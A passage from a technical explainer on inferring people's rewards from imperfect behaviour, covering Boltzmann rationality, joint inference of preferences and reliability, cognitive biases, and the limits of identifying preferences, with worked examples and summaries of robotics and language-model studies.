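Zheng and colleagues tested this on simulated grids, using one α for each whole trajectory. 10% of the trajectories had a reliability of about 0.1 and the rest about 0.9. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ramachandran and Amir's and was better at identifying the anomalous trajectories. It also outperformed a version with a Gaussian prior on γ, whose short tails keep α from getting close enough to zero. The test favoured their method because the simulated noise had almost exactly the form it assumes.

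They also used more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, across about 500 road segments. About 10% of the training trips were either obvious detours or drives without a passenger. The method again did best at predicting new trips with passengers. But drivers without passengers were looking for their next fare, so a low α marked a different goal rather than bad driving. Discarding those trips makes sense for recommending routes to passengers, but teaches nothing about how drivers look for work. If most of the trips had been without passengers, the method would presumably have treated the trips with passengers as noise.

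Alternating between the steps can also reinforce errors. The program treats an action as reliable if it fits the current reward estimates, then re-estimates the rewards mostly from the actions it treats as reliable. A poor starting estimate could therefore lead the program to discard the actions that would have corrected it.

Lerner lets reliability depend on the state, because people may be skilled in some situations and clumsy in others. Each state's cost is θ_R · φ(s) and its reliability is θ_β · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the state's features. The probability of a trajectory depends only on cost times reliability, summed over its states, so swapping θ_R and θ_β leaves it unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from one person's data which vector describes what they want and which describes where they are careful. Lerner proposes using data from several people who share a goal but differ in skill,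 so that the part they have in common is the reward.

### Inferring the reward and β together

With one β for each demonstration, an observer can treat β as another unknown and update it along with θ:

p(θ, β | D) ∝ p(D | θ, β) p(θ, β).

Suppose the observer initially thinks β is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and then sees one walk. This table gives the joint posterior if the walk follows the quiet route and if it follows the detour.

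| | Quiet: w = 0.5 | Quiet: w = 2 | Detour: w = 0.5 | Detour: w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| β = 5 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After the quiet walk, the most probable combination is w = 2 with β = 5. After the detour, 86% of the probability is at β = 0, where every route is equally likely whatever w is. The detour therefore provides almost no evidence about w, and the probability of w = 2 falls only from 0.5 to 0.47. When no candidate reward explains the behaviour, most of the probability moves to low β, and the observer's beliefs about the reward stay close to the prior.

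Bobu and colleagues tested this with demonstrations, in the same 2020 work in which they estimated β from wasted effort. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features measured efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The program evaluated 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and estimated the partition function from 1,500 sampled trajectories.

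| What people tried to do | Did the robot have this feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Belief spread over all the weights at the lowest β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, right weights from all 12 |

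The first two results are what the method is meant to produce. But a simulated demonstration that avoided the person's body perfectly also produced a low β, so a low β doesn't necessarily mean that the person was careless.

The third result is a counterexample. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The program interpreted those paths, with high β, as attempts to protect the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body, and those paths gave a low β. When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, β stayed low, though the laptop explanation remained slightly ahead. A missing feature can go unnoticed whenever the robot has another feature that usually changes along with it. Exposing the error requires a demonstration in which the two goals conflict.

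The last result is a false alarm, because the robot had a feature for what people wanted but its formula didn't quite match what they meant. It measured closeness to the table by summing the distance at every point on the path, so the best trajectory under this feature drops the cup to table height at once and then slides it along. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model. They also expect missing features to be harder to detect when there are more candidate rewards, because one of them will nearly always fit a single demonstration.

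### Learning less from a puzzling push

Updating a whole grid of weights and reliabilities is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues used their quick estimate β̂ for corrections. It compares a push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features. They first reported the experiments on corrections in 2018.

They first recorded pushes from 12 people who had not taken part in the demonstrations. They asked each person to correct one thing, such as the cup's angle or its distance from the table. The robot didn't learn during this stage. Afterwards, they calculated what β̂ would have been with different sets of features. It was significantly higher when the set included the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the features in the set, so a robot that learned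 from every push would have learned something false.

The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. The 521 in the test reflects the number of measurements, but only 12 people supplied the pushes, and each push was used several times with different sets of features.

These recordings show how often each value of β̂ occurs with explained and unexplained pushes. From this, and from the size of the change in features, the program calculates a probability q that the robot's features explain a new push. The usual rule for learning from a push then becomes

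θ ← θ̂ − α q ΔΦ.

In the earlier example with α = 1, a push raised the weight on height from 0.2 to 0.7. With q = 0.1, it would rise only to 0.25. (The value of q depends on the new weight, so the program has to solve for both together.)

A user study with 12 participants compared this rule with the ordinary one. In some tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. Each problem appeared in two tasks, one in which the robot had the relevant feature and one in which it didn't. The experimenters showed participants the target trajectory, then measured regret as the difference in features between that trajectory and the robot's actual one.

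Regret was significantly lower with the new rule when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but did not differ significantly when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). The estimated weights also shifted less with the new rule on the tasks with a missing feature (p = 0.0025). As in the earlier experiment, the analysis treated repeated rounds by the same 12 people much like independent observations, so the exact p-values should be treated with some caution.

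In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule, including less need to undo the effects of their own corrections (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, and the new rule can only keep it from learning something wrong about the table.

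### Separating several kinds of error

A single β combines many ways of falling short of the best choice. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to estimate several of these together with the preferences. They studied language models, which can face the same decision many times without remembering the earlier times. This helps separate random variation from stable preferences.

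Their model has five behavioural parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | How reliably better actions are chosen |
| ε | Chance of a lapse, meaning a completely random choice |
| b | Tendency to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it if b is negative |
| ω | Chance of considering only the current round |
| δ | How much later rounds count when planning ahead |

If there are n possible actions, the probability of action a is

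(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n.

Here p_full is the Boltzmann probability for a player who considers all the remaining rounds, and p_one is the probability for a player who considers only the current round. Both are proportional to exp(βQ), multiplied by exp(b) if the action repeats the previous one.

The preferences consist of weights on money, inequality and the environment, plus an altruism parameter that divides the weight on money between the player's own payoff and the partner's. The absolute values of the three main weights sum to one, which fixes the scale and so gives β a definite meaning. Joint estimation matters because a small contribution to a shared fund could result from low altruism, a failure to look ahead or a lapse. A model without the last two would have to attribute every small contribution to low altruism.

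Abels and colleagues had three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, play three games. In one, players contribute to a shared fund. In another, they risk a loss if their joint contribution is too small, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out. Each game had 500 scenarios, which varied the payoffs, the environmental effects, the number of rounds and the behaviour of a scripted partner, whose rule the models knew. The models played 100 of the scenarios ten times each and the rest once. Each model played under 24 sets of instructions about what to care about, 23 of which correspond to definite target weights, and in one further condition without such instructions.

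The estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between target and estimate of 0.87 to 0.92 across games. The estimates distinguished extremes well, averaging 0.05 when the instructions specified no altruism and 0.93 when they specified complete altruism. Intermediate targets were harder to distinguish, with target weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 giving average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Accuracy also varied by game. Models told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a loss, but 0.42 in the game about a limited resource.

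The joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that kept the instructed preferences and fitted only the behavioural parameters, and better than one that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect choice. No comparison included a model that fitted only the preferences and β, so the results don't show how much the lapses, repetition and short planning add to the ordinary Boltzmann model.

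Parameters fitted in one game also usually predicted the chosen action in the others, without refitting, at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. The exceptions were some transfers to and from the game about a limited resource. Transfer between games is stronger evidence than a good fit within one game, because an error that the model fits as a preference in one game may not occur in another. Abels and colleagues still caution that joint estimation does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making.

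### Checking whether the model fits

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws values of θ and β from the posterior, simulates behaviour with them and compares the simulations with the observed behaviour. If the observed behaviour has a feature that rarely appears in the simulations, the model is missing something.

Whether a model seems to fit depends on which features of the behaviour the analyst compares with its predictions. Suppose that for four weeks a walker takes the quiet route every weekday and the busy route every weekend day, making 20 quiet walks and 8 busy ones. With β = 1, the best estimate of w is 1.92, which predicts exactly 20 quiet walks in 28, so the model fits the totals perfectly. But if the day made no difference, the chance that all 8 busy walks would fall on the 8 weekend days is about one in three million. The walker may have different priorities at weekends,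 or someone else may be walking on those days.

An analyst should therefore compare predicted and observed behaviour on measures that the fitting procedure did not already match. This rules out average feature totals for maximum entropy methods, which match them by design. Better measures are the order of choices, differences between contexts, and how often the same choice recurs under the same conditions.

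The check is still needed when the posterior for β has a large spread. If the walker takes the 4 km detour on ten evenings in a row, joint inference puts nearly all the probability on β = 0. But a walker choosing at random among the three routes would have only about a one in 59,000 chance of taking ten detours in a row. The low β correctly indicates that neither value of w explains the walks, but random choice does not explain them either.

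Abels and colleagues made this kind of comparison with preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tasks. In most of the tasks, language models divided money or traded it against environmental benefits. When not told what to care about, the models seemed to value a partner's payoff about as much as their own in these tasks. In the games, their estimated altruism was close to zero. Abels and colleagues then used the preferences from the tasks to predict the final round of each game, and the models consistently earned more for themselves than predicted. Poor planning can't explain the gap, because no rounds follow the final one.

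Parameter recovery, which Stanley and colleagues tested on simulated players, checks whether fitting the model to simulated choices returns the parameter values that generated them. If it doesn't, the data could not reveal the parameters even if the model were exactly right. Passing this test is not evidence that the model is right about people.

For example, suppose an analyst wants to estimate w and a lapse rate from repeated choices between the original two routes, with β known to be 1. A walker who takes the quiet route 73.1% of the time could have w = 2 and no lapses, w = 2.13 and a 10% lapse rate, or w = 3.04 and a 40% lapse rate. A recovery test would reveal this ambiguity before anyone collected real data, and adding some easy choices would resolve it. If the quiet route were 10 km longer, a walker with w = 2 and no lapses would almost never take it, while one with a 10% lapse rate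 would still take it about 5% of the time.

Lerner describes a recovery test for state-dependent reliability and gives one example, in which the program found the right values on a small grid. Swapping the reward and reliability vectors doesn't change any probability, so the test can only work if the prior or the list of candidate values excludes the swapped pair. Lerner did not run the larger experiments planned for the method.

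Abels and colleagues did not test whether their method recovers known weights from simulated choices. They compared their estimates with the weights the language models were instructed to use, but a model may not follow its instructions exactly, so the instructed weights may not be the true ones. When targets of 1/3 and 1/2 produce nearly the same estimate, the models may have acted in nearly the same way under both instructions, or the two weights may be indistinguishable in these games. Simulating players with weights of exactly 1/3 and 1/2 would help to settle which.

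### Ignoring, asking or adding a feature

When a check finds that no candidate reward explains a person's behaviour, the simplest response is to ignore that behaviour. This is right if the behaviour was a slip, and fairly safe if the robot's current plan is acceptable, since the robot keeps that plan after an unexplained push. But if the person is pushing the robot because they want a cup held upright, the robot won't learn this and they will have to correct it every time.

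Asking the person is better when they are present and the stakes justify an interruption. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should stop and ask if the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every θ, since a single reward with a high β would explain the behaviour. They recommend setting the threshold by trying the method on a few simulated trajectories, because the size of β has no universal meaning. The robot would still sometimes fail to ask because another feature happened to fit the behaviour, as in the laptop example.

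A robot could also keep acting while unsure by minimising the expected cost under the joint posterior over θ and β. If all the probability is at β = 0, this amounts to following the prior. If one θ explains the behaviour perfectly and the others don't, the robot switches to that θ. In intermediate cases, it weights the cost under each θ by that θ's posterior probability, so it needs no threshold.

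Adding a feature is the only response that lets the observer learn the missing concern, but it is easy to add the wrong one. A feature that equals 1 on the third route and 0 elsewhere would explain the walker's detour, since any weight above 2 would make that route better than the busy one. A feature for passing a friend's house, a bakery or a park would explain it too. The route-specific feature explains only that detour. The others also predict choices among other routes, so the observer can test them, for example by watching what the walker does when another road passes a bakery.

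Bobu and colleagues warn that repeatedly changing the feature set to fit the latest data risks overfitting, and that a single correction is far too little evidence to choose among all the features that might be missing. A larger set also needs more varied demonstrations to determine its weights. They suggest switching to a richer set of candidate rewards only when β is very low for every θ, which keeps the simpler model as long as it can explain the person's behaviour.

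## Can systematic biases be separated from preferences?

Suppose a walker has w = 2 and β = 1, but believes that the quiet route is half a kilometre longer than it is. The quiet route then seems 1.5 km longer than the other route, so the walker takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62. An observer who assumes that the walker knows the true lengths will infer that w = 1.5.

More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong value. After 100 walks, the observer's estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, and the true value is 2.4 standard errors away. After 10,000 walks, it is 24 standard errors away. Random mistakes cancel out over many walks, but the misjudged length pushes every choice in the same direction. Observing the walker at other lengths doesn't help. If the walker always adds half a kilometre, w = 1.5 predicts their choices perfectly, so no check of fit can reveal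 the error. Yet a guide who used w = 1.5 would choose the busy route whenever the quiet one was between 1.5 and 2 km longer, and the walker would be worse off.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. If the observer thinks the student overvalues immediate rewards, it would infer that the student enjoys the late nights, and a program meant to help might delete the draft so the student can write it again.

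### Temptation and false beliefs

An observer who knows which biases are likely can include them in the behavioural model and infer them along with the preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the person prefers $100 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), so they will change their mind as the dates approach. Exponential discounting, which multiplies the value by γᵈ, never causes this reversal.

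Their main example is a person looking for somewhere to eat. A vegetarian café lies just beyond one branch of a doughnut shop, and another branch is slightly nearer to the start. In a simplified version, the café is worth 18 and doughnuts are worth 10, with k = 1 per step. The turning to the further branch is five steps along the short route to the café.

| | Steps from start | Value at the start | Value at the turning |
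|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 1.67 | |
| Further doughnut shop | 6 | 1.43 | 5.0 |
| Café, short route | 8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Café, long route | 9 | 1.8 | |

Alice is naive, meaning she expects her future self to share her present priorities. She sets out for the café by the short route but gives in to the doughnuts when she reaches the turning. If she had simply preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the nearer shop. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her change of mind. She knows the short route would end at the further doughnut shop, which is worth only 1.43 to her now, so she takes the long route. If that route took ten steps, it would be worth 1.64 and she would settle for the nearer doughnut shop.

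Alice's path reveals a lot about her preferences. She would set out for the café only if it were worth more than 1.5 times as much as the doughnuts, and she would give in to the doughnuts only if the café were worth less than twice as much. In the posterior that Evans and colleagues calculated, the café is likewise worth more than the doughnuts, but not by too much.

The model treats the value of each restaurant, the strength of discounting, the amount of noise, the person's beliefs and the type of planner as unknowns. It gives them uniform priors and calculates the joint posterior on a grid. When the observer isn't sure what the person knows, other explanations become possible. Alice may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, and Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop that had closed. Beth's path is evidence that she likes noodles if she thought the noodle shop was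 open, but no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw evidence that the person preferred the café and knew the area, then rated explanations for paths like Alice's and Beth's. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, highest. In another, 71 participants wrote their own explanations without that background. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three most probable under the model, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both cases. Temptation fits the paths only for a narrow range of values, as in the example, so it is less probable under the model.

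In the last experiment, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 54% judged that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the result is compatible with an even split, because their reported margin of error is 7 percentage points (about one standard error for 50 people). Agreement with human judges doesn't prove that an inference is right, and the researchers list finding a better standard as a priority.

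### What a known bias can reveal

Hyperbolic discounting is one of many biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, organised a range of them as changes to the Bellman update, the calculation that a planner repeats to find the value of each state:

V(s) ← max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states. A perfectly rational person uses this formula without changes, and each bias modifies one part of it.

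| Part of the formula | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Average that favours better actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities P | Raise to a power n and rescale | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Probabilities P | Multiply by exp(ω × value of outcome) and rescale | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| Reward r | Shrink large amounts and magnify losses | Loss aversion |
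| Reward plus future value | Use the larger of the reward and a mix of the two | Attention to the most intense moment |
| Discount γ | Lower it, or stop after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

For example, the risky shortcut has a reward of −1 half the time and −9 the other half. An optimist with ω = 1 would believe the good outcome was more than 99.9% likely. The trajectory-level model of noisy choice implied the same probability, so using it amounts to assuming that the walker is optimistic.

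A biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the observer knows the bias. The noisy walker's mistakes, for example, revealed more about w than perfect choices would have. Chan and colleagues show that other biases can have the same effect. In one of their grids, a distant square is worth 4 and a nearby one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person always goes to the distant square, so their path gives no information about the nearby one. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearby square if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so their path reveals its value.

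A driving simulation gave a similar result. The simulated driver had one of four reward functions, so a perfect inference would gain log 4 = 1.39 nats of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward function, and the observer gained 0.004 nats. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed and merged otherwise, and the observer gained 0.70 nats. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann policy identifies it completely.

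In small random decision processes, every type of bias tested except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more about the reward from a biased person than from a rational one. However, the best strength for each type was chosen after the results were known, and many other strengths made inference worse.

The benefit also depends on knowing the bias. When the observer instead assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, the posterior could give the true reward less probability than the prior did. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

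### Why behaviour can't identify the bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't identify a person's biases from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer knows the complete policy and has to work out the planner and the reward function from it.

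1. Every reward function fits the policy if the planner is strange enough. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward and follow the observed policy regardless. The data therefore rule out no rewards at all.
2. The observer might prefer simple explanations, and measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.
3. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy, so a pair that fits can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
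4. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations possible.
5. Reversing the signs in any pair gives another that fits. If a person plans sensibly for reward R, the same behaviour also fits someone who plans perversely for −R, and the description is about as long.
6. The explanation most people would accept is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are.

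The fourth step relies on three pairs:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follow the observed policy, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 otherwise |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, 0 otherwise |

All these pairs predict the behaviour perfectly, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit of program length. If the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than an absurd one, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable, and observing the behaviour doesn't change that ratio.

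The sixth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational, so a policy doesn't seem to determine which choices are mistakes. The fifth step is also a little weaker than it sounds. If reversing the signs takes ten extra bits, the prior favours one version by about 1,000 to 1, but which version it favours depends on the programming language, which has nothing to do with the person.

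This problem is worse than the ambiguities that remain when the observer knows how the person plans. Observing the person in new environments can resolve some of those ambiguities, but it can't help here because the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment. A helper who settled on −R would also do the most harm possible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't fix the simplicity prior. Penalising only the planner or only the reward doesn't fix it either, because in each of the absurd pairs one of the two is trivial.

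Observing a person's reasoning might help separate their biases from their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and calls when an opponent bets confidently. The player may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and take the confident betting as a sign that the opponent has the one hand that would win. These motives are opposites, but the call fits both. The reasoning behind the call would differ, so someone who could read it could tell the motives apart, but only after working out what each part of it referred to.

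### Adding assumptions

The observer therefore needs assumptions that don't come from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice or a plausible desire. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about who is acting irrationally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. This would count against a perverse planner, because finding the worst action takes as much effort as finding the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could apply this idea in practice, especially if many biases were efficient only in the environments where humans evolved.

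The observer can also learn the bias from situations in which they already know what the person wants. Suppose roadworks make the quiet route as noisy as the busy one, and the observer is sure that the walker now just wants the shorter walk. When the two routes are the same length, an unbiased walker would choose each half the time. The walker who mistakenly adds half a kilometre to the length of the usually quiet route would take it only 38% of the time. The observer can work out the size of the error from this percentage and correct the estimate of w from 1.5 to 2. This works only if the observer is right about what the walker wants during the roadworks and the walker makes the same error at other times.

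Data from several tasks can also help, if the person plans the same way in all of them. That assumption rules out planners that behave arbitrarily in each new task, but not a person who minimises the reward −R in every task.

Shah and colleagues tested these ideas by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, so one can also work backwards from a policy to the reward that best explains it. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on random 14 × 14 grids. Six made no random errors: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners, one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same planners with Boltzmann noise.

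One method learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another assumed the person was close to optimal. It first trained its planner to imitate an optimal one, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner earned when planning with the inferred rewards.

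| Assumed or learned planner | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network, started optimal, then learned with the rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network, learned with the rewards from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation, near-optimal planner | 71.9% | 98.1% |

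The network that learned from scratch illustrates the impossibility argument by showing that a model can predict a person's behaviour well without learning what they want. It predicted the demonstrators' actions on new maps more accurately than any other method, reaching 72% for the optimal demonstrator, compared with 64% for the network that started out optimal. However, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

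With either extra assumption, learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. Known rewards helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the score was over 98%, compared with at most 77% for the network that assumed Boltzmann noise. But Shah and colleagues concluded that replacing exact planning with a neural network reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it. This holds for the six demonstrators without noise, because exact planning beat both successful learning methods on all of them, even though its model was wrong for five. With noisy demonstrators, exact planning could fail badly, scoring only 8.7% for the one with plain Boltzmann noise. Better planning networks would reduce the accuracy lost by learning, but these methods also used 8,000 demonstrations in which the demonstrator had the same bias in every task, and real people may not.

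### How much can β make up for?

A simpler option is to keep the Boltzmann model and treat bias as noise. This works perfectly for a bias that shrinks all differences in value between options by the same factor, since that is equivalent to a lower β.

Fitting β doesn't work for the walker who adds half a kilometre. Suppose the observer knows that one such walker has w = 2 and sets β to 0.5 to reproduce the 62% rate at which they take the quiet route. A second walker has the same false belief but a w of 3, and takes the quiet route 82% of the time. With β = 0.5, the observer concludes that this walker's w is 4. With the original β = 1, the estimate would have been 2.5, which is closer to the true value. Fitting β changes how far the estimates spread out, but the false belief shifts them all in one direction.

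In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested fitted values of β on simulated people with three biases. They first estimated β from behaviour under known rewards, then used it to infer unknown ones. Compared with assuming β = 1, this reduced the reward lost for people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, but made no difference for optimists. The fitted β often still performed much worse than a correct model of the bias.

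To find out why, the researchers calculated the best β for each of many different rewards. For short-sighted people it was nearly the same each time, so a value learned from one reward could be used for another. For optimists it varied much more, and when the optimism was extreme, no combination of reward and β in the Boltzmann model came close to matching their behaviour. A stable β and a close fit were still not enough to identify the reward when people were extremely short-sighted, because they behaved in much the same way whatever they wanted, and all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well.

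Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who controlled a character that sometimes slipped. Fitting β helped when the program learned from their demonstrations, but not when it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose which kind of evidence to request, because the fitted β led it to rely less on the error-prone demonstrations.

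A single β for each person or type of evidence treats all their answers as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each comparison used to train a language model. One of their examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias of this kind. The comparison then gets

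β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is the value of D at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls.

To see what this can do, suppose three people choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the correct answer. Let x be the amount by which the reward model scores the correct answer above the biased one. The best x maximises

log σ(β_c x) + 3 log σ(−β_b x),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and β_c and β_b are the values for the correct and biased choices. At x = 0 the slope is (β_c − 3β_b)/2. The reward model will therefore prefer the correct answer only if the judge's estimates make β_c more than three times β_b. With one β for everyone, the majority always wins.

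The experiments fit this account. Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 test questions about cognitive biases and simulated people who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time. With a separate β for each comparison, it was correct 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. When the simulated people were biased five times out of six, accuracy with separate βs was 53.5%.

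The judge supplies the information about which answers are mistakes. The method improved on the fixed β by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55%. The judge's verdicts therefore serve as a normative assumption. This assumption is easy to accept for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but harder for biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, since a person who finishes an unpromising project may value keeping commitments. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism in using a language model to decide which preferences are genuine.

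### Beliefs about how the world works

The walker's mistake about the length of the route is a false belief, which the observer could try to infer directly. But different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same choice. In the example of the rainy trips to the park, setting out is worth 1. If the person cares only about arriving and knows that half the trips fail, arriving must be worth 2. If they think they will get there 90% of the time, arriving is worth only 1.11. The difference would matter to someone deciding whether to offer them a lift.

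Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, jointly infer a person's reward and their beliefs about transition probabilities. They note that without further restrictions, a high reward can't be distinguished from excessive optimism. They therefore use a prior that favours accurate beliefs. This prior is the probability that the person's beliefs would have given to the events that actually happened, raised to a power λ.

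If the person reached the park on five trips out of ten, a belief that the chance of success is 50% gives that record a probability of 0.5¹⁰, and a belief that it is 90% gives 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵. The first probability is 165 times the second, so with λ = 1 the prior favours the accurate belief by 165 to 1. With λ = 0.1 the ratio is only 1.7 to 1, and with λ = 0 the prior weights the two beliefs equally. The analyst chooses λ, so the conclusion about how much the person likes the park depends on how well informed the analyst assumes the person is.

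Wei and colleagues mainly wanted to train programs from a fixed set of demonstrations. They found that a large λ makes the learned policy more robust, because the method then makes pessimistic guesses about what would happen in situations the data don't cover. In simulated control tasks, their method outperformed earlier ones. These results are evidence that the method produces good policies, but not that it can recover a person's false beliefs.

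### Biases that come from the model

An observer who looks for biases can also find some that aren't there. Psychologists often study learning by asking people to choose repeatedly between two options, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. They then fit a simple learning rule, in which a person's estimate Q of an option's payout changes after each outcome r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

People's learning rate α can differ between good and bad news. Many studies have found a higher α for good news about the option people chose, and some have found a higher α for bad news about the option they rejected. Researchers call this pattern confirmation bias.

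Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted this rule to a simulated learner with no bias at all, one that used Bayes' rule and always chose the option with the higher expected payout. The fitted learning rates showed the same pattern. The reason is that the standard rule keeps α constant, while a Bayesian learner pays less attention to each new outcome as evidence accumulates. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimate after n outcomes is

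(number of payouts + 1) / (n + 2),

which is the same as using a learning rate of 1/(n + 3) for good and bad news alike. The rate is 1/3 for the first outcome and 1/23 for the twenty-first. As the rate falls, the learner switches between options less often. Confirmation bias also reduces switching, because it drives the two estimates apart. A model with constant rates can reproduce the low rate of switching only by adding a bias.

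Godara refitted data from an earlier experiment with people. After a penalty for extra parameters, the Bayesian model had the best average score, at 22.1 compared with 23.3 for a model with confirmation bias (lower is better). Without the penalty, the confirmation-bias model fitted more closely. Godara suggests that people may combine some bias with a falling learning rate.

A further experiment could help distinguish the explanations. Suppose both options pay out half the time. After many trials, an unbiased learner's estimates will be close to 50%, while a biased learner might estimate 80% for their favourite. The experimenter could then teach them separately about a third option that pays out 65% of the time, and let them choose between it and the favourite. The unbiased learner would usually switch to the new option, while the biased learner would usually stay with the favourite.

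## How far off is the inferred reward if the model of the person is slightly wrong?

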